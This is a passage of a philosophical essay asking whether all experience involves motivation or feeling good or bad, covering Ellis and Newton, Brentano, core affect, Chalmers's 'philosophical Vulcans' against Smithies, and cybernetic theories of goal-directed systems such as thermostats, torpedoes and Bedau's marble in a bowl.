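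Even if attention is necessary, motivation may not be. A sudden bang gets our attention whether or not we were looking for anything. Ellis would reply that evolution has made loud noises important to us. That is probably true, but they can be important because of our evolutionary history without the listener caring about them now. The smiling face is also a problem for his view. If people notice it because it is emotionally important, something in the brain must already have distinguished it from other shapes, which looks like representing the face before caring about it.

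Okwo describes better evidence that emotion steers attention. When they hear a word that could be "die" or "dye", people with anxiety disorders write "die" more often than other people do. In another experiment, everyone was quicker to find a frightening picture among eight similar ones than to find a neutral picture.

Experiments on hunger have had mixed results. Redlich, Memmert and Kreitz (2021), in *Does hunger promote the detection of foods?*, had 240 people either fast for sixteen hours or eat as usual. The researchers expected the hungry group to be better at noticing unexpected food while busy with a task, but it wasn't. *Effects of Hunger on Visual Perception in Binocular Rivalry* reports a test in which each eye was shown a different picture and the viewer saw the two alternately. People saw food pictures for longer at a time when hungry than when full, but hunger made no difference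 to the control pictures. So a need can sometimes affect which of two things someone sees, but none of these experiments shows that someone without a relevant need would see nothing.

Ellis's other main argument concerns timing. When something new appears, the visual cortex at the back of the brain responds first. The parietal lobe, a few millimetres away, responds about a third of a second later, and according to Ellis, the person sees the object only then. Nerve impulses travel at roughly 100 miles per hour, so they should cover that distance almost at once. He concludes that the visual cortex doesn't cause the parietal response. On his account, emotional regions trigger a search in the frontal lobes for what the object might be, the frontal lobes trigger possible images in the parietal lobe, and consciousness occurs when one of these images matches the visual signal.

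The delay doesn't support such a specific explanation. Activity in one brain area can cause a response in a nearby area even after a long delay. The visual cortex might need time to identify the stimulus, or signals might pass back and forth many times before the parietal lobe responds.

It is also doubtful that the late response marks the start of consciousness. Okwo identifies it with the P300, an electrical wave recorded over the parietal lobe. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, studied the main part of this wave, the P3b. Their participants experienced images less clearly when they didn't have to report them, but this loss of clarity didn't affect the size of the wave. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* describes a P3b in response to colours that participants apparently hadn't noticed, but only when the colours were relevant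 to the task. *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity* also links the wave to task relevance, for faint touches.

*Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* notes that in some of these experiments participants were asked whether they had seen irrelevant images only after a block of 600 trials, so they may have been relying on poor memories. But if the wave does reflect relevance, Ellis has the order backwards, because the wave would show the brain responding to the importance of something the person had already seen.

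### Two meanings of "directed"

The second premise may seem more plausible than it is because "directed" can mean either being about something or aiming at something. In the first premise, it means being about something. If it means aiming at something, the second premise is nearly trivial, since whatever is aimed at an outcome is pursuing it. Someone who doesn't notice the change of meaning could conclude that every experience pursues something, but that doesn't follow. Similarly, it doesn't follow from "Anna is at the bank" and "banks have water running past them" that Anna is near a river.

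The two kinds of directedness also fail in different ways. If the woman at the station takes the stain for a large spider, her experience is wrong about the wall. If her train never comes, she doesn't get what she wants, but she hasn't necessarily been wrong about anything, since she may have expected it to be cancelled.

Ellis and Newton can reply that their theory connects the two kinds of directedness through anticipation, rather than relying on the word alone. To see the stain as a stain, the woman must expect, for instance, that it would feel flat if she touched it and wouldn't run away. If it does run away, that both frustrates her expectation and shows that her experience was wrong. On their view, for her experience to be about a stain is just for her to have suitable expectations about how it would respond to her.

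This is a serious proposal, and it would explain why Ellis can move so easily between perceiving and acting. But it connects aboutness with expectation, and expecting something doesn't involve wanting it. A person can expect rain while hoping for sun, or while not caring either way. Ellis and Newton require what they call "interested anticipation", and the word "interested" adds the caring. They need a separate reason to think that all anticipation is interested, and the experiments on attention and timing don't provide one.

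### Idle looking and disinterested thought

The woman at the station is a counterexample if she has no interest in the stain. So is someone who remembers, for no reason, that Canberra is the capital of Australia. People have thoughts like this all day, and each is about something.

Ellis (2008) denies that such states are free of motivation. In *Non-consummatory Motivations*, he criticizes theories that trace every motive back to needs like hunger, which go away once satisfied. If those were the only needs, a well-fed, comfortable animal would have no reason to do anything, but cats play and explore, and people seek out puzzles. Ellis thinks that complex living systems have their own tendency towards more active states, which he calls "extropy", and that curiosity and play come from it. The woman may not need anything from the stain, but she is bored, and her gaze wanders because she wants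 something to occupy her.

This is convincing as psychology, since boredom is unpleasant and bored people look for distraction. But it only explains why she is looking around. She wants a distraction, and a poster would have served as well as the stain. The second premise requires her interest to help make the experience about the stain in particular, and a general wish for something to look at doesn't do that. There is also a danger that Ellis will be able to find a motive for any experience. If looking at something shows interest in it and looking away shows interest in something else, no observation could count against his view.

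Marchetti (2025), in *Emotion, Consciousness, and Attention*, takes a position between Ellis and his critics. He believes that we learn from every experience how objects and our own activities affect us, but he regards emotion as only one type of experience, which helps us regain our balance after something unexpected. On this view, the woman's experience could include the information that the stain makes no difference to her, so it would relate to her interests without involving any emotion. Someone attracted to Ellis's theory could accept this, but would have to give up the conclusion that all experience is emotional.

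### Causes and parts of an experience

A photographer who loves herons waits all morning in a marsh and takes a picture of one. Her love of herons explains why the picture exists and why it shows a heron, but it isn't part of the picture. Motivation might likewise explain why someone has an experience, and why it is of one thing and not another, without being part of the experience.

The evidence from attention, hunger and timing concerns what leads up to an experience, so at best it supports a claim about causes. Prinz raises the same objection to a related theory, defended by Alva Noë and Kevin O'Regan, that seeing depends on knowing how things would look if we moved. Noë (2006) writes in *Précis of Action in Perception* that "perceiving is a way of acting." Prinz replies that people can still see after diseases destroy their neurons for movement, and he mentions a woman with fairly normal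 vision whose eyes have never been able to move. He also asks us to imagine looking at a uniform red field and then at an equally bright blue one. They look different, but there seems to be nothing we could do with one that we couldn't do with the other.

Ellis can accept most of this. A paralysed person still wants things and can still imagine acting, which is all Ellis's theory requires. The two coloured fields are a bigger problem. If red and blue can look different when they offer the same actions and interest us equally, what an experience is about can't depend only on what we could do or how much we care. Ellis could say that the senses supply the colour while motivation supplies the feeling, but then motivation is no longer what makes the experience about red.

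He does intend motivation to be part of experience and not just a cause of it. On his account, consciousness consists of interest, imagery and sensory signals resonating together, so taking away the interest would take away part of the experience. That fits his claim in the interview that felt motivation supplies the felt side of consciousness. But in his 2014 paper he writes, more cautiously, that emotion and motivation are necessary for consciousness though they needn't themselves be conscious. An unconscious motive could be part of the brain process that underlies an experience without contributing anything the person feels. The argument from directedness to emotion works only if motivation is a part of the experience that the person can feel.

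On Ellis's account, the woman at the station starts looking around because she is bored. She scans the wall expecting more plain brick, and the stain interrupts her. She understands it partly through what she could do, such as wiping it with a wet cloth, and her slight relief at finding something to look at is part of seeing it. A critic would say that boredom made her eyes wander, the contrast between brown and grey made them stop, and she then saw a brown patch. On this view, any relief she felt accompanied the experience but was not part of it.

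Both accounts fit everything the woman does and says. To decide between them, we would have to change her interest while keeping her attention on the stain. Suppose she hears that her train is two minutes away and keeps looking at the wall, although she no longer needs distracting. Most people would expect the stain to look the same to her. Ellis could answer that some interest must remain, or she would have looked away. As long as he treats attention as proof of interest, this test can't disprove his account.

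The station manager, standing beside her, looks at the same stain and sees a leak. His worry seems to be part of how the wall looks to him, and if he stopped worrying, his experience would change. So caring can be part of a perception. But the second premise requires caring to be part of every perception, including the woman's, and Ellis and Newton's evidence doesn't show that it is part of hers.

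## Does every experience feel good or bad?

The woman at the station is still looking at the brown stain. Her train is two minutes away, so she is no longer bored, and she doesn't have to clean the wall. Does seeing the stain feel even slightly good or bad to her? If it does, and if the same is true of everything that anyone sees, hears or thinks, then the argument's conclusion is true even if its premises are flawed. Some philosophers and psychologists have reached that conclusion, or something close to it, without claiming that experiences pursue anything.

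### A feeling about each mental act

Brentano was one of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano (1838-1917)*, he thought our awareness of hearing a note is part of the hearing itself, not a second act that inspects it. He added that the hearer also takes pleasure or displeasure in the hearing, and that this feeling is part of the act too.

Brentano makes the claim in two steps, which appear in the section headings of *Psychologie vom empirischen Standpunkte*, the German original of his 1874 book. He first says that such a feeling often exists alongside the awareness, then that it accompanies all our mental activities without exception. Rancurello (1966), in *Brentano's Empirical Psychology*, translates the second heading as saying that the feeling "is found in all psychic acts".

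It is harder to show that experiences always feel good or bad than that they often do. There is some reason to think that awareness of hearing must always be present, because a sound that someone heard without being at all aware of it would arguably not be a conscious sound. The same doesn't seem to be true of pleasure, since a listener would still hear a note that neither pleased nor displeased her. Brentano's classification of the mind may have made this difficulty look smaller than it is. He sorted mental phenomena into presentations, judgements, and phenomena of love and hate, and he matched each class with one part of our inner awareness. An act without any feeling towards itself would not have fit this scheme.

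Brentano later gave up the claim that every experience includes feeling. By 1907, when he published his studies of the senses, he thought that seeing and hearing involve no feeling in themselves. He thought the pleasure we take in a colour or a chord belongs to other bodily sensations that accompany the seeing or hearing.

Even his original claim would have given limited support to the argument from directedness. The feeling he had in mind is about the act of hearing, whereas the third premise requires a feeling about how a pursuit is going. The two can differ, since a man might be delighted that his team has won and still dislike listening to the newsreader's voice.

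### A background that never switches off

The psychologists James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett offer a more modern reason for thinking that affect is always present. In work from 1999 onwards, they describe "core affect", a simple feeling that varies in valence and in arousal (from sleepy to worked up). A calm, content person is high in valence and low in arousal. Core affect doesn't have to be about anything, and Russell and Barrett hold that everyone always has it. Russell compares it to feeling one's body temperature, which is there all day although people notice it mainly when they are too hot or too cold.

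The claim that every experience feels good or bad is plausible as a description of ordinary waking life. If you ask people how they are feeling, they can nearly always answer, and they don't seem to be making the answer up on the spot. Some theorists go further and treat affect as the basic form of consciousness, from which all other forms develop.

But a background feeling belongs to the person at a given time, and it may not belong to each thing they experience. For example, the woman at the station may be mildly content while she looks at the stain, without the sight of the stain itself being pleasant.

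A defender could answer that a person's experiences at any moment form a single whole, so contentment affects how all of it feels. That happens in strong moods, as when Kind's elated woman found even an overflowing bin wonderful. But the third premise concerns particular pursuits, and a mood that has lasted since breakfast gives the woman no information about the stain. The evidence for core affect therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that a conscious human being always has some affective state, though Russell and Barrett allow that this state can be neutral.

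### Experiences that matter to their subject

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022) propose in *Consciousness matters* that every conscious perception carries some value for the perceiver, even if the value is close to zero and the perceiver never thinks about it.

Their argument starts with cases where experience obviously makes a difference. A patient can get the same nutrients from a drip or a hospital meal, but even a bad meal gives the patient something the drip doesn't. Two wines can contain the same calories even though we enjoy only one of them. They argue that the extra value in each case exists only because someone has the experience. They think the value of experience explains much of what people do. For example, people jump off cliffs with a parachute because they want to know the feeling of flying, not because it is good for them.

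Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry extend the claim beyond easy cases, such as meals and cliffs, to all perception. They cite work on "micro-valence", the idea that people automatically like or dislike even dull objects such as teapots, umbrellas and telephones. They also describe a brain-imaging study in which people judged the age of faces, houses and paintings. Participants' brain activity varied with how much they liked each picture, as measured in a separate session, even though liking was irrelevant to the task.

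The separate session strengthens this study, because people who have to say which of two umbrellas they prefer may invent a preference on the spot. But people do have tastes in faces, houses and paintings, so a stain or a grey rectangle would be a harder test. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry admit that the evidence so far is scant, and they left the question open in their later paper with Moncoucy and Dołęga. The brain could also rank a picture without the person feeling anything about it. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry accept that valuation can happen without consciousness. Food has value for a bacterium, which on their view neither feels nor cares. So they would need further evidence that people feel the automatic ranking of houses.

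Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also rely on a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert. Suppose you were offered a large reward for never experiencing anything again, while still behaving exactly as you do now. Most people would refuse. In a variation by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, you must choose between losing all experience and living a life that is always slightly unpleasant. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry expect that most people would still choose to have experiences.

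If they are right, experience is worth having even when it feels bad, so its worth can't consist in feeling good. The thought experiment supports the claim that experience matters to people, but it separates mattering from valence, and the argument's conclusion is about valence. Declan Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, also doubts that people value experience as such. He says that if an accident were going to leave him in a permanent coma, he wouldn't care whether he heard a single unending tone or nothing at all. People who refuse Siewert's offer may be thinking of particular experiences they would miss, such as the taste of steak (Smithies's example).

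### Is neutral a kind of feeling?

The most direct reply is that many experiences don't feel good or bad. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers writes that we seem to have plenty of perceptions and thoughts with "insignificant or nonexistent affect". He adds that scientific models of affect allow for positive, negative and neutral states, and that if there are two poles, it is hard to deny a neutral point between them.

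Chalmers's phrase covers both insignificant and nonexistent affect. Believers in micro-valence already expect some affects to be very small, so only an experience with no affect at all would be a counterexample to their view. Introspection is a poor way to tell the two apart, because a very faint liking would seem much the same as no liking.

The argument from the midpoint has a similar weakness. Air at 0 °C still has a temperature, unlike the number seven, which has none. If neutral affect is like zero degrees, then a person looking at a blank wall has a valence of zero, and the defender can say that affect is present. The scientific models Chalmers appeals to seem to work this way, since they count neutral as a state of affect.

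An experience can also have zero overall valence for different reasons. If you sit in a warm bath with an itch on your back, the pleasure and the annoyance might cancel out, so that you feel neither good nor bad overall even though you feel both. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry suggest that an experience's overall value may combine many features, and on that view some "neutral" experiences could contain quite a lot of affect. Valence might also pass through zero without staying there for more than an instant, as a swing passes through its lowest point.

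These replies protect the word "every" but weaken the defender's conclusion, which was about felt states that are good or bad for their bearer. A value of exactly zero is neither. If the sight of the stain scores zero because the woman's brain has checked it and found nothing to like or dislike, then an evaluation is always present, but an evaluation need not feel like anything. A thermostat set to 20 °C works out its error signal at 20 °C as well as at 15 °C, but at 20 °C there is no error, not even a slight one.

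Indifference can sometimes be felt. Someone who expected to be upset at seeing a former partner may vividly notice that they don't care. A defender might insist that neutrality always has a feel like this, perhaps the flat feeling of not minding. But this person is reacting to something they had reason to care about, and it would be strange to say that the woman also feels her indifference to each brick in the wall.

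A neutral value is still different from no value, just as having an empty bank account is different from having no account. The woman could have disliked the stain, and might start to if someone told her it was blood, whereas a camera pointed at the wall couldn't dislike it. So neutral experiences, if they exist, refute the claim that every experience feels good or bad, but it could still be true that only beings who can feel good or bad have experiences. To test that, we would need a conscious being that can't feel good or bad.

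### People who feel less

No known human being is in that position, but some people have lost part of their affect, or never had it.

In pain asymbolia, people feel pain but don't seem to mind it. Moncoucy and colleagues describe patients who can tell where they are injured but say they no longer care. They show no distress, don't ask for the painful stimulus to stop and don't protect themselves in the usual ways, even when they risk lasting harm. The cause is typically damage to the brain between the cingulate gyrus and the insular cortex, or a drug that acts on the opioid system. Some people who have had surgery on the cingulate region for chronic pain say much the same.

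Moncoucy and colleagues use asymbolia to illustrate their view that signals in the body don't feel like anything until other brain systems use them. This is an odd use of the case, because the patients say they still feel something even though their pain no longer matters to them. The case more naturally suggests that the sensation of pain can occur without its badness. If even an injury can produce an experience that doesn't feel bad, it is easier to believe that seeing a brown stain can. It doesn't follow that the patients' pain has no valence at all, and they can presumably still enjoy other things, such as food.

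A second group of patients have lost the ability to start activities on their own. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described people with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. Left alone, these patients may sit for hours doing nothing. Their emotional reactions are usually flat, and they don't complain of being bored. When asked what they are thinking about, they often say that their mind is blank. But if someone prompts them, they can hold a conversation or work through a problem, sometimes as well as before the damage.

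This condition partly fits what Ellis's theory would predict. The patients have little motivation and few thoughts of their own, which suggests that wanting things does a lot to keep a mind busy. But they evidently see and understand the person who prompts them. Ellis could say that the prompt gives them a motive for a while, but that would mean a very slight motive is enough for full perception. The patients' reports of blankness are also hard to interpret, because someone who lacks the motivation to describe their thoughts might also say "nothing".

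Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, hardly feels pain, and Chalmers reports that she also has little or no experience of fear, anxiety, sadness or suffering. Researchers studied her after a hand operation for which she needed almost no pain relief. They found a mutation that raises her level of anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Chalmers says she comes close to meeting half the conditions for a being without affect, because she seems to lack negative feelings. But she has plenty of positive ones, so her case can't show what perception is like when nothing feels good or bad.

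People with anhedonia, which often comes with depression, feel little or no pleasure. But people with depression usually still feel bad. Smithies points out that conditions like this weaken the capacity for affect without removing it.

These cases show that perception doesn't depend on any particular kind of affect at its normal strength. One person loses the badness of pain, another loses fear and sadness, a third loses pleasure and a fourth loses drive, and all four go on seeing and hearing. Perhaps someone could lose all of these and still see, but the cases don't show it. Perception might need some affect without needing any particular kind, just as a table may stay up if you remove any one of its four legs but not if you remove all four.

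### Philosophical Vulcans

No patient lacks affect entirely, so philosophers imagine beings who do. Chalmers calls them philosophical Vulcans, after the seemingly unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They consciously see, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow, whereas the Vulcans on television have emotions that they have learned to control. A philosophical Vulcan wouldn't eat a good meal for enjoyment or get angry in traffic, but Chalmers thinks it might still work on a scientific problem or help its neighbours because it judged these things to be important.

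Vulcans are hard to imagine because, as Smithies warns, people tend to leave some affect in. Taking away bodily pleasure and pain isn't enough. Smithies borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman, in which an injured motorcyclist has had so much anaesthetic that he has no sensations, but he is still pleased to be alive. A Vulcan can't be pleased about anything in this way, or feel drawn to something it wants. If you picture a Vulcan scientist absorbed in what she sees through her microscope, you have probably given her an interest that she isn't supposed to feel.

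In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Joshua Shepherd describes, but doesn't endorse, the objection that Vulcans are impossible. According to this objection, any being clever enough to do science will find some thoughts hard and others easy, and will be curious about how things turn out. Effort, ease and curiosity all seem to feel slightly good or bad. Shepherd agrees that human thinking is full of such feelings. But to show that Vulcans are impossible, one would have to show that thinking can't occur without such feelings. He thinks that would be hard, partly because people readily talk about desires and preferences that aren't conscious.

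That last consideration isn't very strong, because the objection is about conscious thought, and the existence of unconscious preferences doesn't tell us whether conscious thought could be free of feeling. But Shepherd is right about the burden of proof. The fact that human beings find hard sums tiring doesn't show that every possible thinker would.

Chalmers defends the possibility of Vulcans by appealing to neutral experiences. If a perception can be neutral, then affect isn't essential to perception, so a being could presumably have perceptions without affect. But humans who have neutral experiences can also feel good or bad, which Vulcans can't. Someone who thinks a neutral experience has a valence of zero could accept all of Chalmers's examples and still deny that Vulcans are possible, because on that view even a neutral experience has a valence.

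Like the creature Whiting describes, an imagined Vulcan shows only that the claim that every experience feels good or bad isn't true by definition. The claim might still be true because of how brains work, or because of some deeper, undiscovered fact about consciousness. A person who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, even though all water contains it. A defender of the claim would then have to identify the fact that makes it true, and neither core affect nor micro-valence supplies it.

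### Could a Vulcan want anything?

Vulcans are also a possible counterexample to the third premise, that a conscious being feels its pursuits go well or badly. If a Vulcan can spend years pursuing a cure for malaria and feel nothing when it succeeds, then conscious pursuit is possible without affect, provided that the Vulcan really wants the cure.

Chalmers says that a Vulcan looking for a cure does desire one. It believes the cure is important, is motivated to look for it, and does what it thinks will help, as beings with desires normally do. He points out that people do many things that bring them no pleasure, such as putting the bins out, and he distinguishes two kinds of desire. We want fine food because we will enjoy it, but we may want to advance science because we judge it worthwhile. Vulcans have only desires based on judgments of what is worthwhile.

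He also appeals to neuroscience. Kent Berridge, who studies reward in the brain, separates "wanting" from "liking". Rats that have lost nearly all of the chemical dopamine in certain brain areas won't seek food and will starve unless someone feeds them. Yet if an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths, they lick their lips as healthy rats do. They seem to like the sugar without wanting it. In addiction, people can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Berridge puts the two words in quotation marks because he is describing brain processes that may occur without being felt.

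Berridge's findings separate motivation from pleasure, but Chalmers treats them as separating motivation from affect. An addict who doesn't enjoy a drug may still feel a craving for it, and the craving may feel awful. Smithies allows for such cases. He notes that hunger and unrequited love can be unpleasant while presenting the food or the loved one as attractive, and he counts that attraction itself as affect. So the findings are evidence against the theory that wanting something means expecting pleasure from it, but not against the theory that wanting something at least sometimes means feeling drawn to it.

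Galen Strawson and Smithies both hold affective theories of desire. Strawson imagined two kinds of being that help explain why. His Weather Watchers care about the weather and have hopes and feelings about it, but they can't move or do anything. His Aldebaranians move about as if they had goals, driven by internal states that work very much like desires, but they have no affect. Although only the Aldebaranians act, it is natural to say that a Weather Watcher wants the sun to come out, and much less clear whether an Aldebaranian wants anything.

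Smithies argues for the affective theory with an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman has a strange disposition to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, he gets no pleasure from turning radios on, and silence doesn't bother him. Smithies reasons as follows:

1. If you want something for its own sake, you have at least some reason to try to get it. Someone who wants gin has a reason to order gin.
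2. Radioman's disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios, even when it would cost him nothing.
3. So Radioman doesn't want to turn on radios, although he is motivated to do it.

According to Smithies, Radioman lacks any tendency to feel attracted to turning on radios. If he felt like doing it, the way a child suddenly feels like doing a handstand, that would be reason enough. Vulcans never feel like doing anything, so Smithies concludes that they have motives but no desires.

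Chalmers replies that Radioman may have a desire, and even a reason, though not a very good one. His better point is that Vulcans aren't much like Radioman. Radioman can't say what is good about turning on a radio, whereas a Vulcan can explain why a cure for malaria would be good. Smithies answers that a belief about what is good can only pass on the reasons that support it, not provide a new reason to act. But if the belief rests on good reasons, such as the number of children who die of malaria, it is hard to see why passing them on isn't enough. Chalmers adds that one could raise the same difficulty about any justified belief, including mathematical ones, and few people conclude that mathematicians need to feel something to be justified.

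Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument about reasons. The two sides disagree less about caring than they appear to. Chalmers allows that someone could define caring as a feeling, in which case the Vulcan values the cure without caring about it. The philosopher David DeGrazia, whom Shepherd discusses, imagines angels who do what is right and feel nothing about it, and doubts that they have anything at stake. If "pursuing or caring" in the second premise means caring in this felt sense, Vulcans don't do it. But they do pursue things, so the third premise is false of them if the phrase means pursuing.

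Another way to defend the third premise is to read it as requiring only that a conscious being be aware of how its pursuits are going. On that reading it may well be true, but it no longer leads to the conclusion that every experience carries affect. Birch, as Shepherd quotes him, says that a Vulcan would still register in experience whether its projects were succeeding. When a trial of the drug fails, the Vulcan consciously notices the failure, and in that sense it experiences its pursuit as going badly. But noticing that something has gone badly is different from feeling bad about it, as when a doctor sees on a chart that a stranger's treatment has failed.

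Most of this literature is about the ethical consequences of the dispute over Vulcans. Smithies holds that only beings with a capacity for affect matter morally for their own sake, while Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. Chalmers expects the disagreement to become practical if engineers build machines that consciously perceive and think before anyone knows how to give them feelings.

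Even Smithies, who ties desire closely to affect, doesn't think all experience is affective. He describes a creature he calls the Blob, which drifts along the sea floor. When something red floats past, the Blob sees it and thinks "That is red", but it is entirely indifferent to whether red things come or go. Smithies finds nothing incoherent in this. If he is right, the Blob has experiences that are about something, though it doesn't pursue anything or feel good or bad. Radioman, by contrast, reliably brings about a certain result without feeling anything about it, which makes him much more like a thermostat than the Blob is.

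## When does a control system have a goal?

Radioman turns on every silent radio he sees, and a thermostat turns on the heater whenever the room gets cold. It is natural to describe both as trying to bring something about, but few people would say the same of a marble that always rolls to the bottom when released inside a bowl. Yet if an aim is only a tendency towards some outcome, the marble has one too. According to the second premise, directedness involves pursuing or caring, so the argument needs an account of what pursuit is and whether something without a mind can do it.

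### Purpose as feedback

The best-known modern attempt to define purpose without mentioning minds is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). It classified behaviour by what an outside observer can see, so that the same terms would fit animals and machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this attempt grew from Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's work during the Second World War on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

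They first separate active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for what it does, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. They admit that this is vague and rely on examples. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its own behaviour isn't purposeful because its hands aren't moving towards any final state. A gun's isn't either, because it can fire at random just as well as at a target. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose built into the way it works.

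The torpedo steers by negative feedback, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposeful behaviour of this kind "teleological". They add that all purposeful behaviour may need signals from the goal at some point, even if a frog's strike at a fly is too fast for new signals to guide it once it starts. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, then swings wider with each correction. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more as they lift a glass to their mouths, until the water spills.

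The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost all of this. In their 1950 reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener list his complaints, which include their use of the word "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. Taylor worried that nobody can identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A stray firework burns its own fuel and ends up in a definite spatial relation to a pond, but the pond wasn't its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues can answer that a firework, unlike a torpedo, doesn't correct its course.

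Taylor proposed instead that purposeful behaviour comes from a desire for something and a belief about how to get it. He used both words broadly. A man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it, and he can also have a desire without feeling it. On this proposal, we can't say whether a thermostat has a goal until we know whether it has beliefs and desires. It is easier to grant that it has them if we adopt Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which we may credit a thing with beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour well.

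### A target that is not there

Suppose a crew fires a torpedo at what they take to be a ship, but no ship is there. The torpedo circles, listening, until its fuel runs out. It seems to be seeking a ship, but it receives no signals from one, so such signals can't be what gives it this goal. People have also spent years looking for things that never existed, such as cities of gold.

A thermostat avoids this difficulty because its error signal depends only on the sensor and the dial. If the heater breaks in January, the thermostat can still signal an error even though the room may never reach 20 °C. Rosenblueth and colleagues also describe the error as the gap between a system's present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose", which fits the thermostat better than signals from the goal. But the word "interpreted" raises Taylor's worry again about who is doing the interpreting.

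The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a related problem about a cat crouching at a mousehole when nothing comes out. Its behaviour is consistent with waiting for a mouse or for a bird. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, examines the obvious solution, which is to ask what the cat would do in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased and caught it, and perhaps that makes the mouse its goal.

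This fails in both directions. Suppose that if a mouse had appeared, the cat's owner would have brought out salmon at that moment and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. The cat was still waiting for a mouse, though it wouldn't have caught one. As Scheffler points out, the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, though it wasn't waiting for cream. Adding "unless something gets in the way" doesn't help if that means anything that would stop the cat from catching the mouse, because the condition is then true of every cat, and even of things without goals, such as teapots.

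Tugby suggests that we might accept goal-directedness as a real disposition that explains what a system would do, rather than consisting in what it would do. The torpedo could then have a goal even in an empty sea. But we would still need to know which things have the disposition, and whether the marble is one of them.

### The marble in the bowl

Other philosophers, including Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, looked for the mark of a goal in a system's pattern of behaviour. Two features became standard:

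- **Plasticity:** the system reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
- **Persistence:** when something disturbs the system, within certain limits, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A bacterium in water where the sugar concentration rises in one direction has both. Many bacteria swim in short runs, then tumble to face a random new direction, and they tumble less often while the concentration is rising. So wherever a bacterium starts, it drifts towards the sugar on average, and if the water knocks it off course, it recovers.

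A thermostat has them too. It brings the room to 20 °C from 12 °C or from 18 °C, and it makes up for heat lost through an open window. In a heatwave it can only keep the heater off, but the definition allows for such limits.

The marble also passes this test. It reaches the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side, and if you flick it, it rolls back. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because almost anything that settles into a steady state will pass. Nagel himself saw that if nearly every process has a goal, we learn nothing about a process by calling it goal-directed.

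Nagel and others thought that the marble was too simple to count as goal-directed and tried to say what kind of complexity it lacked. Bedau answers with pendulums that meet the proposed requirements but still have no goal. If a goal-directed system must depend on at least two independent variables, we can hang a pendulum from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If the system needs two independent forces pulling it back, we can use a steel bob and put a magnet underneath.

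Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also wrongly exclude a simplified example that Bedau takes from Nagel, in which a mammal's blood stays at about 90% water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. The kidneys and muscles each respond only to the state of the blood, so they are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet.

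Nagel's most promising idea was that the system's own structure must link the disturbance to the correction, so that the link isn't just a law of nature. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone unhitches the governor, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, since it won't roll back to the bottom if someone smashes the bowl. Bedau's last pendulum hangs in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it still has no goal despite this roundabout mechanism.

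The pendulums are convincing counterexamples to a test based only on outward behaviour, but less convincing against the 1943 account, because none of them measures how far the bob has strayed and uses a separate supply of energy to correct the error. When you push a marble up the side of a bowl, your push supplies the energy that brings it back. Bedau says that accounts based on internal feedback fail for similar reasons, and cites another of his papers for a general argument. But if an engineer fitted a pendulum with a sensor and a motor that drove the bob back to a chosen point, we would be much more tempted to say that it had a goal.

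### Goals that are good for something

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because no value is involved. Nobody need be better off when it reaches the bottom of the bowl, whereas a woodpecker benefits from hunting for grubs and an engine's users benefit from its governor.

To test this, he keeps the marble's motion the same and adds a beneficiary. In one case, an animal keeps its balance using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. In another, a person puts a marble in a bowl on a table to check whether the table is steady. In both cases the marble seems to be part of something with a goal, although it rolls exactly as before. A larger system without a beneficiary isn't enough, since a marble-like arrangement in a lifeless solar system would still have no goal.

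Bedau uses "good for" to mean more than "helps to keep going". A steady flow of water keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool has no interests. Water is good for a plant, which can be better or worse off regardless of what anyone thinks about it. He treats benefit as necessary but not sufficient for a goal. He also allows that the benefit need not be real, as long as a suitable person believed in it or intended it.

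Rosenblueth and Wiener, whom Tugby cites, raise the difficult case of a weapon that turns out to be organized to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. If it follows them round corners and corrects for every dodge, it certainly seems to be pursuing them, though nobody intended this or benefits from it. Bedau could say that the weapon is malfunctioning and that its goal is still the enemy. That seems right about what the weapon is for, but not about what it is steering towards. The philosopher Hans Jonas, a critic of cybernetics, drew a related distinction between serving a purpose and having one.

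Bedau's account requires something to be at stake in a goal. If he is right, a goal needs a beneficiary, but the beneficiary doesn't have to care about the goal. He says, for example, that water is in a plant's interests even though the plant takes no interest in it, since plants presumably have no psychological attitudes.

### A small thing inside a large field

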